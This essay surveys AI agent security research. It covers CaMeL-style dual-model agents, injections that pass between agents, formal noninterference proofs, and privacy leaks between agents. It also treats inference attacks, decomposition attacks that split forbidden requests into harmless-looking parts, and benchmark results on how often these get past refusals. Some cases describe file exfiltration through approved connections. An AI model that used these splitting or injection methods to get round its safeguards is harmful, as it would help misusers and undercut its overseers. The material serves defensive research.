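*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system made of CaMeL agents can be less secure than each agent in it. In the paper's systems, a coordinating agent hands subtasks to other agents, and each agent treats the one above it as its user. The coordinating agent's privileged model never reads outside data, but its program can paste that data into a message to another agent, whose privileged model reads the message as a trusted instruction from its user. This can happen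 even when every agent follows its own rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, some request will cause this failure in any such system that has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy splits each message into two parts. The first may contain only trusted instructions, and the receiving privileged model reads it. The second holds outside data, which the model can use but not read. The interpreter enforces the separation and keeps the labels attached as data moves between agents.

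Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three arrangements with five models, using 949 attacked runs for each combination. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and never with the two-part messages. Without CaMeL, the success rate varied widely between models, from 36.1 per cent against GPT-4.1 to 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this result does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because large contests in which attackers could adapt have found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

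On a separate set of 112 tasks about industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the two-part messages lowered it by only another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two. An operator who already accepts the loss from CaMeL therefore has little reason to leave messages between agents unprotected.

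### Agents that use a screen

The dual-model pattern seems much less suitable for *computer-use agents*, which view a screen and then click and type. An ordinary agent of this kind checks the screen after every action to decide on the next one, but a privileged model isn't allowed to see the screen.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever the screen might show. A quarantined model describes what is on the screen. A further check compares this description with a question in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the program follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

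The system retained up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance. That figure is generous, since it comes from 109 tasks that an ordinary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed and counts a task as done if any of five attempts worked. The divided agent completed 28 per cent of them on the first attempt, which is still more than one might expect when the planner can't see the screen. Performance depended much more on which model did the planning than on which model viewed the screen. The planners in the study date from around 2025, so current models would probably do better.

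Misleading content on a page could still steer the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan, and the extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent this. Labels are also less useful here than in CaMeL's usual setting, because a policy can judge a request to send money to a certain account more easily than a click at a certain point on the screen, which could have almost any effect.

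### Proofs about divided agents

Test results can't show that no attack will succeed, and tracking labels is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter left a value marked as public although it depended on a secret. They therefore designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation carries labels forward, and proved its main security property in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The property, a form of *noninterference*, is that changing the secret data doesn't change the likelihood of anything an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. They also proved that endorsing outside data as trustworthy can't by itself leak a secret.

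The proofs cover any program a model writes in the language, so they are much broader than a guarantee about one agent. They still depend on a person to label the sources correctly and to put checks on the tools that need them. Garby and colleagues add that a privileged model that endorses data too freely can let false data past those checks.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests reveals its user's free hours to anyone who asks, as the user intended. Dongol instead compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can use it to distinguish two possible values of the user's data, the attacker could also distinguish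 them using the copy. Revealing the user's free hours passes this test because the copy would reveal them in reply to a genuine meeting request, but revealing a password-reset code fails because the copy would not do so.

Dongol then proves that a simple rule is enough for any plan. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the system must withdraw every tool that an injection could call and never give those tools back. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the times when the model obeys injections are fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The tools must be withdrawn at the moment of reading, because if the agent reads an email and loses its sending tool a step later, an injection can send something in between.

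Under this rule, the letting agency's agent could summarise the tenant's email but could not then write to the plumber. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the twin loses the tool too. As Dongol points out, a system that refuses every action is perfectly secure in this sense, so someone has to measure separately whether the agent still does its job.

The definition can also be too lenient. For example, a twin might let an attacker guess a secret number and answer only whether the guess is right. If an injection makes the real agent reveal the whole number, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers, some guess to the twin would have told them apart. Dongol offers a stricter version for cases where the amount revealed in one run matters.

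Nikolaou and colleagues add a formal check to CaMeL that searches the privileged model's program, before it runs, for any path that breaks a rule. If the agency requires a manager's approval before every refund, the check would find a path that pays a refund without approval. CaMeL alone would detect this only when the program reached the refund, perhaps after much wasted work. The check then sends a description of the faulty path to the privileged model, which repairs the plan. The check can occasionally reject a safe plan because it simplifies how loops behave.

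By contrast, *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) allows no repairs. Its privileged model gets one attempt at a plan, and the request fails if that plan fails a check. Girrens and Wang worry that repeated feedback would let an unsafe plan change little by little until it passed. That worry is strongest when the feedback contains outside data. Nikolaou and colleagues run their check before the agent has fetched anything, so letting the model try again seems a reasonable risk there.

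### Tasks that resist division

Suppose the tenant writes that the plumber has retired and recommends a heating engineer instead. An ordinary agent would read this and change its plan. A privileged model that never reads the email can adapt only if its program already has a branch for that case. Most of the failed tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a worker couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned those for nearby dates, and the program continued anyway.

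Better planners can anticipate more of these surprises, which is probably why the strongest models lost least in that study. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies. Once an operator turns on policies that keep outside data away from sensitive actions, the agent also fails when a task needs a data flow that the policies forbid, and a better planner can't do much about that.

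Girrens and Wang built SPA, an agent that labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and stores results between requests. In their example, a user asks the agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday, so an attacker's account number saved on Monday could cause harm a day later. SPA keeps the label on the stored invoice and shows the privileged model only a description of the invoice. Attackers succeeded in none of the ordinary AgentDojo tests and in 0.2 per cent of those with linked requests, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, a system by Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova.

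| System | Tasks | Measured by | Completed without label checks | Completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Banking | Garby and colleagues | 67–71% | 38% |
| TypeGuard | Slack | Zhou and colleagues | 71% | 38% |
| SPA | All AgentDojo tasks | Girrens and Wang | 53% | 29% |
| SPA | Linked requests | Girrens and Wang | 63% | 35% |

The systems, models and tasks differ, but in every row the checks prevent the agent from doing a little under half of the tasks it could otherwise do. Girrens and Wang attribute the loss in their results mainly to legitimate tasks that have to act on outside data. Paying an invoice is one example, since the amount and account number come from whoever sent it.

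Tasks are hardest to divide when the outside data is also the instruction, as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document. In one of the reruns by Garby and colleagues, the privileged model handled such a task by writing a program that carried out any instructions in the file, which undid the separation. An operator can ask the user to confirm each sensitive step or endorse the data in advance. Either way, someone still has to decide whether to trust the document, even when the agent is divided.

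### Leaks between honest agents

Information can also end up in the wrong compartment without an attack. Suppose the letting agency's repairs agent has details of a tenant's medical condition because the condition affects when a plumber can visit. The repairs agent might pass those details to a scheduling agent that needs only a time.

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with no attacker through different layouts of agents. Protected information appeared somewhere in the agents' messages, logs or outputs between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent of the time, depending on the layout. But the share that reached agents added in the larger layout rose from zero to 52.2 per cent. The zero is true by definition, because the smallest layout had no extra agents. Still, the result shows that adding workers can spread information widely even when the total amount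 of leakage hardly changes. Leakage also differed 150-fold between the software frameworks that connected the agents.

An operator who reads only the final answers will miss many leaks of protected information. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite AgentLeak, a 2026 benchmark by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, in which shared memory and messages between agents leaked protected information at 2.1 times the rate of the final output. Checking only the final output missed 41.7 per cent of the violations.

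Deleting everything sensitive is a poor solution, because some agents need the information. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that first checks whether the particular recipient may have it. The filter reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7 to 29.25 per cent, about as far as blanket deletion did, but kept 94.1 per cent of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5 per cent for blanket deletion. Nearly all the remaining leaks happened because the software failed to recognise the sensitive information, which is often the harder problem when one agent paraphrases another.

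Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC* ("Minimum-Necessary Communication"), avoid some of that difficulty by deciding beforehand what an agent may send. In their example, one agent knows why a user is unavailable, and the coordinator needs a meeting time. The application's developer writes rules for several possible messages, from the full explanation down to a single free slot. The system sends the least revealing message that still lets the coordinator do its job. General Groves tried to run the exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos in much the same way.

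Each message also carries limits on what it may be used for, who may receive it, how long it remains valid, and whether anyone may forward, log or store it. A separate program enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the receiving model remembering or obeying them. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues gave their system and a text-rewriting filter the same short message to release. Both protected the message's content equally well at first, but only their system stopped later agents from forwarding it or retrieving it after it had expired.

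A series of small disclosures can still reveal the secret. If the coordinator learns one free slot each week, it may eventually work out that the user has a standing appointment. One version of the system therefore estimates how much each message adds to what a recipient could infer, and stops when the total reaches a limit. But the system can choose only among messages the developer has provided for, and it can't control a channel that bypasses it. It would suit a letting agency's scheduling system better than an open-ended research project.

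### Capping the damage

All these designs try to control what reaches a model or what it passes on. An operator still needs least privilege in case those controls fail. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes risk as a combination of the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown as agents have gained wider access. On one test of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7, the attack success rate was about 0.1 per cent for single attempts and 5 or 6 per cent after 100 attempts that adapted to its defences. The second figure is more relevant to an agent that reads strangers' documents all day.

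Human approval turned out to be a weak limit. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approved about 93 per cent of its requests for permission, and they paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic has come to rely more on restricting what an agent can reach, and its three main products do this in different ways:

- In its chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files.
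- Claude Code works on the user's machine inside a sandbox. It can read files and change those in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent.
- Claude Cowork, which is for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen. Passwords and other credentials stay outside.

The differences reflect who uses each product. A programmer can often judge whether a command is safe, while most office workers can't, so Cowork has a firmer boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement.

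An agent kept inside a firm boundary still needs some connections to the outside. An outsider showed Anthropic that a malicious file could make Cowork send a user's files out through a connection that Anthropic had approved because the product couldn't work without it. The virtual machine had worked as intended. Anthropic had treated its list of approved connections as a list of safe destinations, but it concluded from the incident that approving a destination means permitting everything an agent can do there. Similarly, a letting agency that allows its AI agent to connect only to the agency's email provider has in effect allowed it to write to anyone.

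## How harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole

Compartments limit what any one worker can reveal, but they do much less to stop a user from combining answers from many workers. People who run statistical databases have faced the same problem for decades, and their version is easier to follow because it involves only arithmetic.

Suppose a firm lets its staff ask the payroll database for totals, but never for one person's pay. An employee asks for the total pay of the ten people in an office and gets 520,000. She then asks for the total for everyone in the office except the manager and gets 465,000. Both queries follow the rule, but together they reveal that the manager earns 55,000. This is an example of the *inference problem*, in which permitted answers let someone work out a forbidden one.

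A rule against queries about small groups doesn't stop someone from using a database to learn about one person. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gives the example of a medical database that includes a Mr X. One query asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and another asks how many people not named X have it. Both queries cover almost everyone in the database, so it can answer them correctly without breaking the rule, but the difference between the answers shows whether Mr X has the trait.

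Sometimes a single published figure is enough to expose private information. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes a teacher who announces that three students failed an exam. Charlie, who likes to harass other students, has already found out everyone's grade except Alice's, and only two of those students failed. He concludes that Alice failed too. Without the other grades, the announcement would not have revealed her result.

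### Auditing and noise

One defence is *query auditing*. Before answering, a program checks whether the new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal something protected, and refuses if it would. In the payroll example, the program would answer the employee's first query and refuse her second.

Dwork considers full auditing computationally infeasible. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) adds that users can collude, so two employees could ask for one total each and combine the answers. Refusals can also reveal secrets. Shmatikov credits an example to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim in his lecture slides, *Query Auditing*. In payroll terms, suppose a user knows that three people earn 150,000 in total, and the auditor refuses to reveal the highest of their salaries. That figure would disclose someone's pay only if all three earned the same, so the refusal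 shows that each earns 50,000.

An auditor can avoid this by deciding whether to answer using only the queries and the earlier answers. The user could then predict every refusal, so learns nothing from it. But the auditor must refuse to reveal the highest salary whenever someone has asked for the total, even though the answer would almost always be safe.

*Differential privacy* avoids refusals by making every answer slightly wrong. The database adds random noise, so that one person's presence hardly changes the chance of any particular answer. Formally, a randomised procedure *K* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ by at most one person, and any set of answers *S*,

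Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = ln 2, about 0.69, one person's presence can at most double the chance of any answer.

The noise has to hide the largest difference that one person could make to a total. If nobody at the firm earns more than 100,000, Dwork's standard method at ε = ln 2 would make a single total wrong by about 144,000 on average. To release two totals under the same overall guarantee, the firm has to double the noise on each. An employee who subtracts one total from the other then gets an estimate of the manager's pay that is off by about 433,000 on average.

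That protects the manager, but a total of 520,000 is useless with an average error of 289,000. At a firm with 10,000 staff and the same average pay, the total would be 520 million and the same error would be under 0.06 per cent. Differential privacy therefore has little effect on the accuracy of answers about large groups but makes answers about small groups too inaccurate to use. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies use it, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

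How many questions a system can answer accurately while protecting privacy also depends on whether it keeps track of what people ask. *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State* (Dwork, Naor and Vadhan, 2012) studies servers that share a database of *n* people but don't tell each other about the queries they receive. Under differential privacy, such servers can give reasonably accurate answers to only about *n*² counting questions. A system that keeps track of queries can coordinate its noise and answer exponentially more. But its answers may then reveal something about what other people have asked, which those people may want to keep private.

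### The mosaic theory

When governments decide which documents to release, they worry about what people could infer from them. The legal scholar David Pozen, quoted by the security law website Just Security, describes the *mosaic theory*, in which items of little use alone "take on added significance" in combination. American agencies have increasingly invoked the theory since the September 2001 attacks to resist requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

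Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but that people in legal disputes usually offer it as an argument. The argument is hard to rebut because almost any document could be part of some mosaic, and an outsider who hasn't seen the rest can't show otherwise. Charles Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding material even when the risk is questionable. Pozen considers it especially prone to abuse by nature, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*.

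Courts can limit how much an agency withholds. The FBI once had a policy of withholding all records from the previous 25 years that showed how it had processed requests for its investigative files. A federal court in Washington rejected this policy as inconsistent with the Freedom of Information Act, and the FBI replaced it with a narrower one, as *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017) recounts.

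Officials who classify documents disagree about whether a collection of harmless items can be secret. Under a NASA regulation, *§ 1203.302*, it can be if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the standard for secrecy and that the individual items don't reveal. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argues that such a collection can't be secret unless the compiler added something of substance. Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, reasoned that an adversary who can get every item can also compile them, and that if releasing each item does zero damage, so does releasing all of them.

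The payroll example is a counterexample to the sum-of-zeros argument, because the two totals harm the manager only when someone combines them. Quist makes a better argument with his "keystone" principle, which forbids officials to divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If someone cuts up a secret photograph like a jigsaw puzzle, at least one key piece has to stay secret. By this principle, the firm should protect one of the two totals, and it has to choose which one before it answers a request for either.

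A keystone works when one office controls all the pieces and knows in advance what they could reveal. An AI company is in a much weaker position because it would have to anticipate every harmful whole and find a piece of each that it could withhold. Many of those pieces are ordinary facts that other users need and any library holds.

### What counts as a decomposition attack

A language model's user can combine answers as the employee did. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) sets out conditions that make the idea precise. In a slightly simplified form, let *h* be a harmful aim, *K* what the user can already do without the service, and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ the service's answers to *n* requests, where *n* is at least two. The requests form a decomposition attack if:

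1. The service refuses a direct request for *h*.
2. *K* alone is not enough to achieve *h*.
3. A safeguard that saw any one of the requests, with no history, should allow it.
4. *K* and any single answer are not enough to achieve *h*.
5. *K* and all *n* answers together are enough.

The employee's two payroll queries meet all five conditions. If she had already known the manager's salary, they would have failed the second. Charlie's case fails the fourth, because he had collected so much himself that he needed only one number from the teacher. So whether a set of requests is an attack can depend on what the user already knows.

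*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses a looser condition, that some subset of a user's messages together amounts to a known harm. Allowing a subset matters in practice because a real user's history is full of unrelated requests.

| Activity | Who intends harm | Where the harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | In one forbidden answer |
| Gradual persuasion | The user | In a forbidden answer late in a conversation |
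| Prompt injection | An outsider | In something the model does for the outsider |
| Decomposition attack | The user | Only in the combined answers |
| Ordinary project work | Nobody | Nowhere |

A *jailbreak* tricks a model into giving an answer that its developer has forbidden. Gradual persuasion does this over many turns, starting with innocent questions and escalating. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, point out that both must eventually get the model to produce something forbidden, which an output filter could catch. A decomposition attack never needs a forbidden output. It also differs from prompt injection, in which the model acts against its user's real wishes, because the model in a decomposition attack does exactly what its user asks.

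Ordinary project work is much harder to tell apart from misuse. An accountant preparing an annual report might ask for an office's total pay on Monday and for the total without the manager on Tuesday, because managers' pay goes in a separate table. The employee made the same two queries. Unlike the employee, the accountant could have stated the whole purpose and still received the figures. But people seldom explain a whole project before asking a question about it, so a monitor usually has to guess the purpose.

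### Judging one answer at a time

Some of the same researchers had argued a year earlier that no safeguard that judges one text at a time can guarantee safety. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with a forbidden text *w*. It consists of parts *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and a structure *S*, which determines how the parts fit together:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

Anyone can divide a text this way, down to single letters if necessary, and a model that couldn't produce letters would be useless. So every forbidden text can be divided into permitted parts. If a user requests those parts in separate sessions, a filter that checks each answer has no access to the other parts or to the structure. It can confirm that each answer is permitted, but it can't rule out that the answers together form *w*.

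The researchers call such requests *mosaic prompts*. They credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea. His fictional robots could not knowingly harm a human, but several of them could together poison someone if each did something that seemed innocent.

Making the filter stricter doesn't remove the problem. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one object out of about a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Similarly, Glukhov and colleagues show that a model with only two permitted replies could in principle convey any text. They make an exception for a model restricted to a fixed list of approved exchanges, because the provider could check their combinations one by one. But even 100 approved answers form more than 75 million possible sets of five.

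Their paper also argues that judging even a single output can be impossible. If a user and a model might share a code that the filter lacks, any innocent-looking text could stand for a forbidden one.

These results concern guarantees, and a safeguard can be useful without one. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who already knows how to arrange the letters of a forbidden text gains nothing by getting the letters from a model. The danger is greatest when the parts are large enough to be useful but small enough to look harmless. The researchers conclude that providers have to assess the practical risk case by case.

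They also recommend treating this as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring requests in aggregate could supply some of the context that a filter lacks. But *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that splitting requests between sessions removes even the shared conversation history, so a monitor would first have to find the related requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* includes a proof about the case where nothing links the requests.

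### Measuring what leaks

A better measure of risk would ignore letters that the user could already arrange and count only what the user gains. Glukhov and colleagues proposed one in 2024, called *impermissible information leakage*. For a question with one forbidden answer, let *p*₀ be the probability that the user assigns to that answer before using the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

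*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

Suppose the employee begins with a 10 per cent belief that the manager earns 55,000 and, after some permitted questions, raises it to 90 per cent. Using natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If her belief had instead risen from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, it would also have grown ninefold, but the leakage would be only about 0.02, because the measure multiplies the logarithm by *p*₁, her final belief, which would still be very low. If several answers are forbidden, the measure adds up their scores. Becoming certain of a wrong salary doesn't count as leakage, which suits a provider that cares only about dangerous truths.

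The provider then sets a limit, ε, on the average leakage from any one answer, even for the worst question any attacker might ask. This ε is different from the ε in differential privacy. To enforce the limit, the provider needs to know which questions and answers are forbidden and what attackers might already believe. It also needs a safe reply, such as a blank, that reveals nothing.

Each of these is a strong assumption. The researchers tested their measure on multiple-choice questions, which have known right answers, but most real tasks don't. Nobody knows the prior beliefs of everyone who might misuse a model. And the payroll auditor's refusals show that a refusal can reveal information if it depends on the secret.

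For *k* questions asked in separate sessions, Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total leakage is at most *k*ε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if, given the secret, the answers are independent or completely determined. The payroll totals meet neither condition, because someone who knows the manager's salary can't work out either total from that alone, but can work out each total from the other. The extra term is therefore large, and the firm could limit what each total leaks without protecting the salary from someone who has both.

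### The price of a guarantee

To show what a guarantee might involve, the researchers describe a system that blanks answers at random. If *L* is the most that one answer could leak, the system gives the real answer with probability

*t* = ε / *L*

or always, if ε is larger than *L*. A blank is worth nothing to an honest user, so the model's average usefulness also falls to a fraction *t* of what it was. Suppose *L* is 1 and the provider wants ten questions to leak no more than 0.1 in total. Even if the answers don't depend on one another, ε has to be 0.01, and the model answers one question in a hundred.

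A more sophisticated system could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every system that keeps the leakage below ε. An honest user can learn at most ε plus an allowance from an answer, and the allowance depends partly on how much the user's question differs from the forbidden ones. Someone who wants a cake recipe need not lose much. The loss is greatest for someone like a biology student whose honest question overlaps with a dangerous one, and no system can eliminate that loss while keeping the guarantee.

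Database researchers mostly avoid this conflict because they want to learn about groups while keeping facts about individuals secret. Dwork rejects privacy measures that compare people's beliefs before and after they use a database, because a useful database should change beliefs. Suppose a database gives the average height of Lithuanian women. A reader who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than that average can now work out his height, even though he isn't in the database. Differential privacy therefore compares the results with and without one person's data, and doesn't try to prevent every inference.

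A similar comparison usually isn't possible for dangerous knowledge in a language model, because that knowledge isn't one person's record, and removing it may also remove what honest users came for. The leakage measure partly answers Dwork's objection by counting only changes in forbidden beliefs, but this makes it only as good as the list of what is forbidden.

### Information and its use

Glukhov and colleagues define a forbidden concept as knowledge that would be dangerous or otherwise undesirable for someone to have. The payroll example fits this definition well, because the manager may feel wronged as soon as the employee knows the figure, whatever the employee does with it.

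A leakage score is less suitable for harms that someone has to carry out. A person who learns a dangerous fact may lack the money, equipment, skill or wish to act on it. Even the secrecy rules that Quist worked under let officials classify information only if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. A high leakage score shows that a user has come closer to knowing something, but lack of knowledge may not have been the main obstacle to doing harm.

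The definition also misses harm that doesn't require anyone to learn anything. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) mention models whose outputs are instructions to a tool, such as an email program. The tool may combine permitted instructions into a harmful act, even if the user never learns how the parts fit together. Now that models routinely work as agents, this is a serious gap. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* avoids this gap by listing the operations a task requires and checking which of them the answers supply. This method covers code and other finished work as well as facts, though it still measures only whether an attacker has the means, not whether they use them.

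If the information itself is the harm, the provider has to keep it from everyone, including the biology student. If the harm comes from its use, the provider can give vetted researchers more than it gives strangers, and can count on other obstacles to stop some of the people who learn too much. I think the second view fits most serious misuse better, but it requires the provider to judge people's purposes, which are harder to observe than answers. The leakage measure, for example, would give Charlie the same score as a kind classmate who did the same subtraction, because both would have learned the same thing about Alice.

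## Evidence that split requests get past safeguards

Glukhov and colleagues proved that no filter that judges one answer at a time can guarantee safety. Their proof doesn't show how often split requests succeed in practice, or how much a misuser gains when they do. Researchers have tried to measure both, and AI companies and security firms have described cases in which real users split harmful work.

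### What a misuser gains

A guarded model adds to the danger only if it helps someone do what they couldn't otherwise do. *Uplift* measures that difference. It is the misuser's success rate with the guarded model minus their success rate with a weaker, unguarded model alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, write it as

uplift = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

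where each *r* is the share of a set of harmful tasks that the misuser completes correctly. The misuser's other models belong in the calculation because, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), testing each model on its own misses risks that come from combining them.

A test made up of easy questions can't show much uplift over an older model, however badly the safeguards fail. Suppose a newspaper runs a crossword competition, and an AI company has trained its best model not to help with the clues. A cheat also has an older model with no such rule, which solves 95 of the 100 clues. If the cheat gets all 100 answers out of the better model, the safeguard has failed completely, but the uplift is only 5 percentage points. In a harder competition, the older model might solve 10 clues and the better one 60, even with some refusals,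 an uplift of 50 points.

Many safety tests are easy in this sense. Brown and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, and most models scored above 80 per cent, including weak ones. With tests of dangerous knowledge, the problem is often instead that guarded models don't refuse the questions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions in WMDP, a leading test of knowledge relevant to weapons, so nobody would need to split those questions to get an answer.

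### Fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues wanted questions that were hard, refused and answerable. They had a model rewrite WMDP's multiple-choice questions into 4,800 more harmful candidates, then applied three filters:

1. Three strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which became the answer key. This left 4,042 questions.
2. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have strong safety training, had to refuse the question. This left 1,227.
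3. Two weaker models had to get the question wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity.

The biology questions seem to test biology. Across ten models, scores on them correlated at 0.94 with general biology ability, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's own biology questions.

GPT-5 answered about 1 per cent of the 50 questions correctly when asked directly and 45 to 51 per cent when the researchers split them. Across seven models with safeguards, the increase was generally largest for those that refused most. Splitting gave worse results than asking directly on ordinary questions that a model was willing to answer. The increase therefore came from avoiding refusals, not from any general benefit of working in small steps.

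That increase is larger than the uplift from GPT-5. The weak model scored near chance, which is 25 per cent on four-option questions, so the uplift was roughly 20 to 25 percentage points. With only 50 questions, a score near 50 per cent could be off by about 14 points in either direction as an estimate for similar questions. That margin is too wide to rank models with close scores, but it can't explain a rise from 1 per cent to 45.

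The choice of weak model matters more. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, both from 2024, to decide which questions were hard. They found similar uplift when the misuser used other open models. But two of the three models that set the answer key, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are also free to download. A question stayed in the test only if the three models agreed on its answer, so each of them would score 100 per cent by construction. Someone able to run DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3 had nothing to gain from GPT-5 on these questions.

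Agreement is also an imperfect substitute for a biologist's judgement. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that strong models often make the same mistakes, so the answer key may count some wrong answers as right. The experiment shows that splitting a task can recover knowledge that a model would refuse to give directly, but it doesn't test whether someone misusing the models could do the laboratory work.

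*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* reports a larger experiment that used 600 harmful aims and free-form answers instead of multiple choice. Within the same model family, larger models could give answers that, once combined, other models judged more useful than those from smaller models.

### Agents that carry out tasks

Agents can do harm directly, so a test can check what they did as well as what they said. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with real database, file-storage, programming and chat software. Nearly half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A program checked about three-quarters of the success conditions by inspecting the systems afterwards to see whether the agent had made the change. A language model judged the rest, at least in part.

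Each agent received every task whole and, separately, as a series of requests in fresh sessions. To check that each request was harmless on its own, the researchers showed the requests one at a time to three filter models, which passed about 97 per cent of them. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the filters at least 94 per cent of the time.

| Model | Refused whole tasks | Refused any part of split tasks | Completed whole tasks | Completed split tasks |
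|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with strong refusals | 88–96% | 6–17% | under 3% | 43–68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |
| Small Llama model without refusals | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

The six models include three released in 2026: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. The researchers ran these only once each to save money, after finding little variation between repeated runs of smaller models. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are smaller, older models from the same families. After reading the agents' records, the researchers attributed this to overthinking, not greater caution. Across all seven models, refusals accounted for at most a third of failures on split tasks.

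Compared with the small Llama model, which completed nothing, the six models provide an uplift of 43 to 68 percentage points. But the Llama model never attempted the split tasks, which are easier as well as less suspicious. Qwen3-Coder completed 16 per cent of the whole tasks and 32 per cent when they were split. It refused 24 per cent of the whole tasks, but if it had succeeded on those as often as on the others, it would still have completed only about 21 per cent. Most of its improvement therefore probably came from easier steps.

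Qwen3-Coder is also free to download. A misuser could already complete 32 per cent of the split tasks with it, and the six better-guarded models would add about 11 to 36 percentage points. This uplift is still substantial, but much smaller than it first appears from the table.

Experiments of this kind also have to allow for inconsistent refusals. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reran tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had previously refused, without splitting them, and found a success rate of 27.9 per cent. A researcher who assumed a baseline of zero would wrongly attribute those successes to splitting as well. DecompBench avoids this mistake by measuring whole and split tasks separately.

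The same experiments suggest why splitting works on agents. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Opus refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step. Sonnet also rarely refused when another agent assigned it parts of a task. If a model mainly checks for harm when it first sees a request, it has little reason to refuse a part that looks harmless.

DecompBench leaves out much of what a real misuser would face. Its agents started with working access to the systems they were to misuse, whereas an outsider would first have to get that access. It also leaves defences against splitting to future work, so its results measure how often models refuse but not how often a company would notice the account behind the requests.

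### Cases that Anthropic caught

Before an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the perpetrator asked ChatGPT several harmless-looking questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues cite this as an example of misuse spread over many requests. The case is weak evidence of uplift, though, because a search engine could probably have answered the fireworks question. It is also unclear from the questions whether the perpetrator was hiding anything from the model to evade its safeguards.

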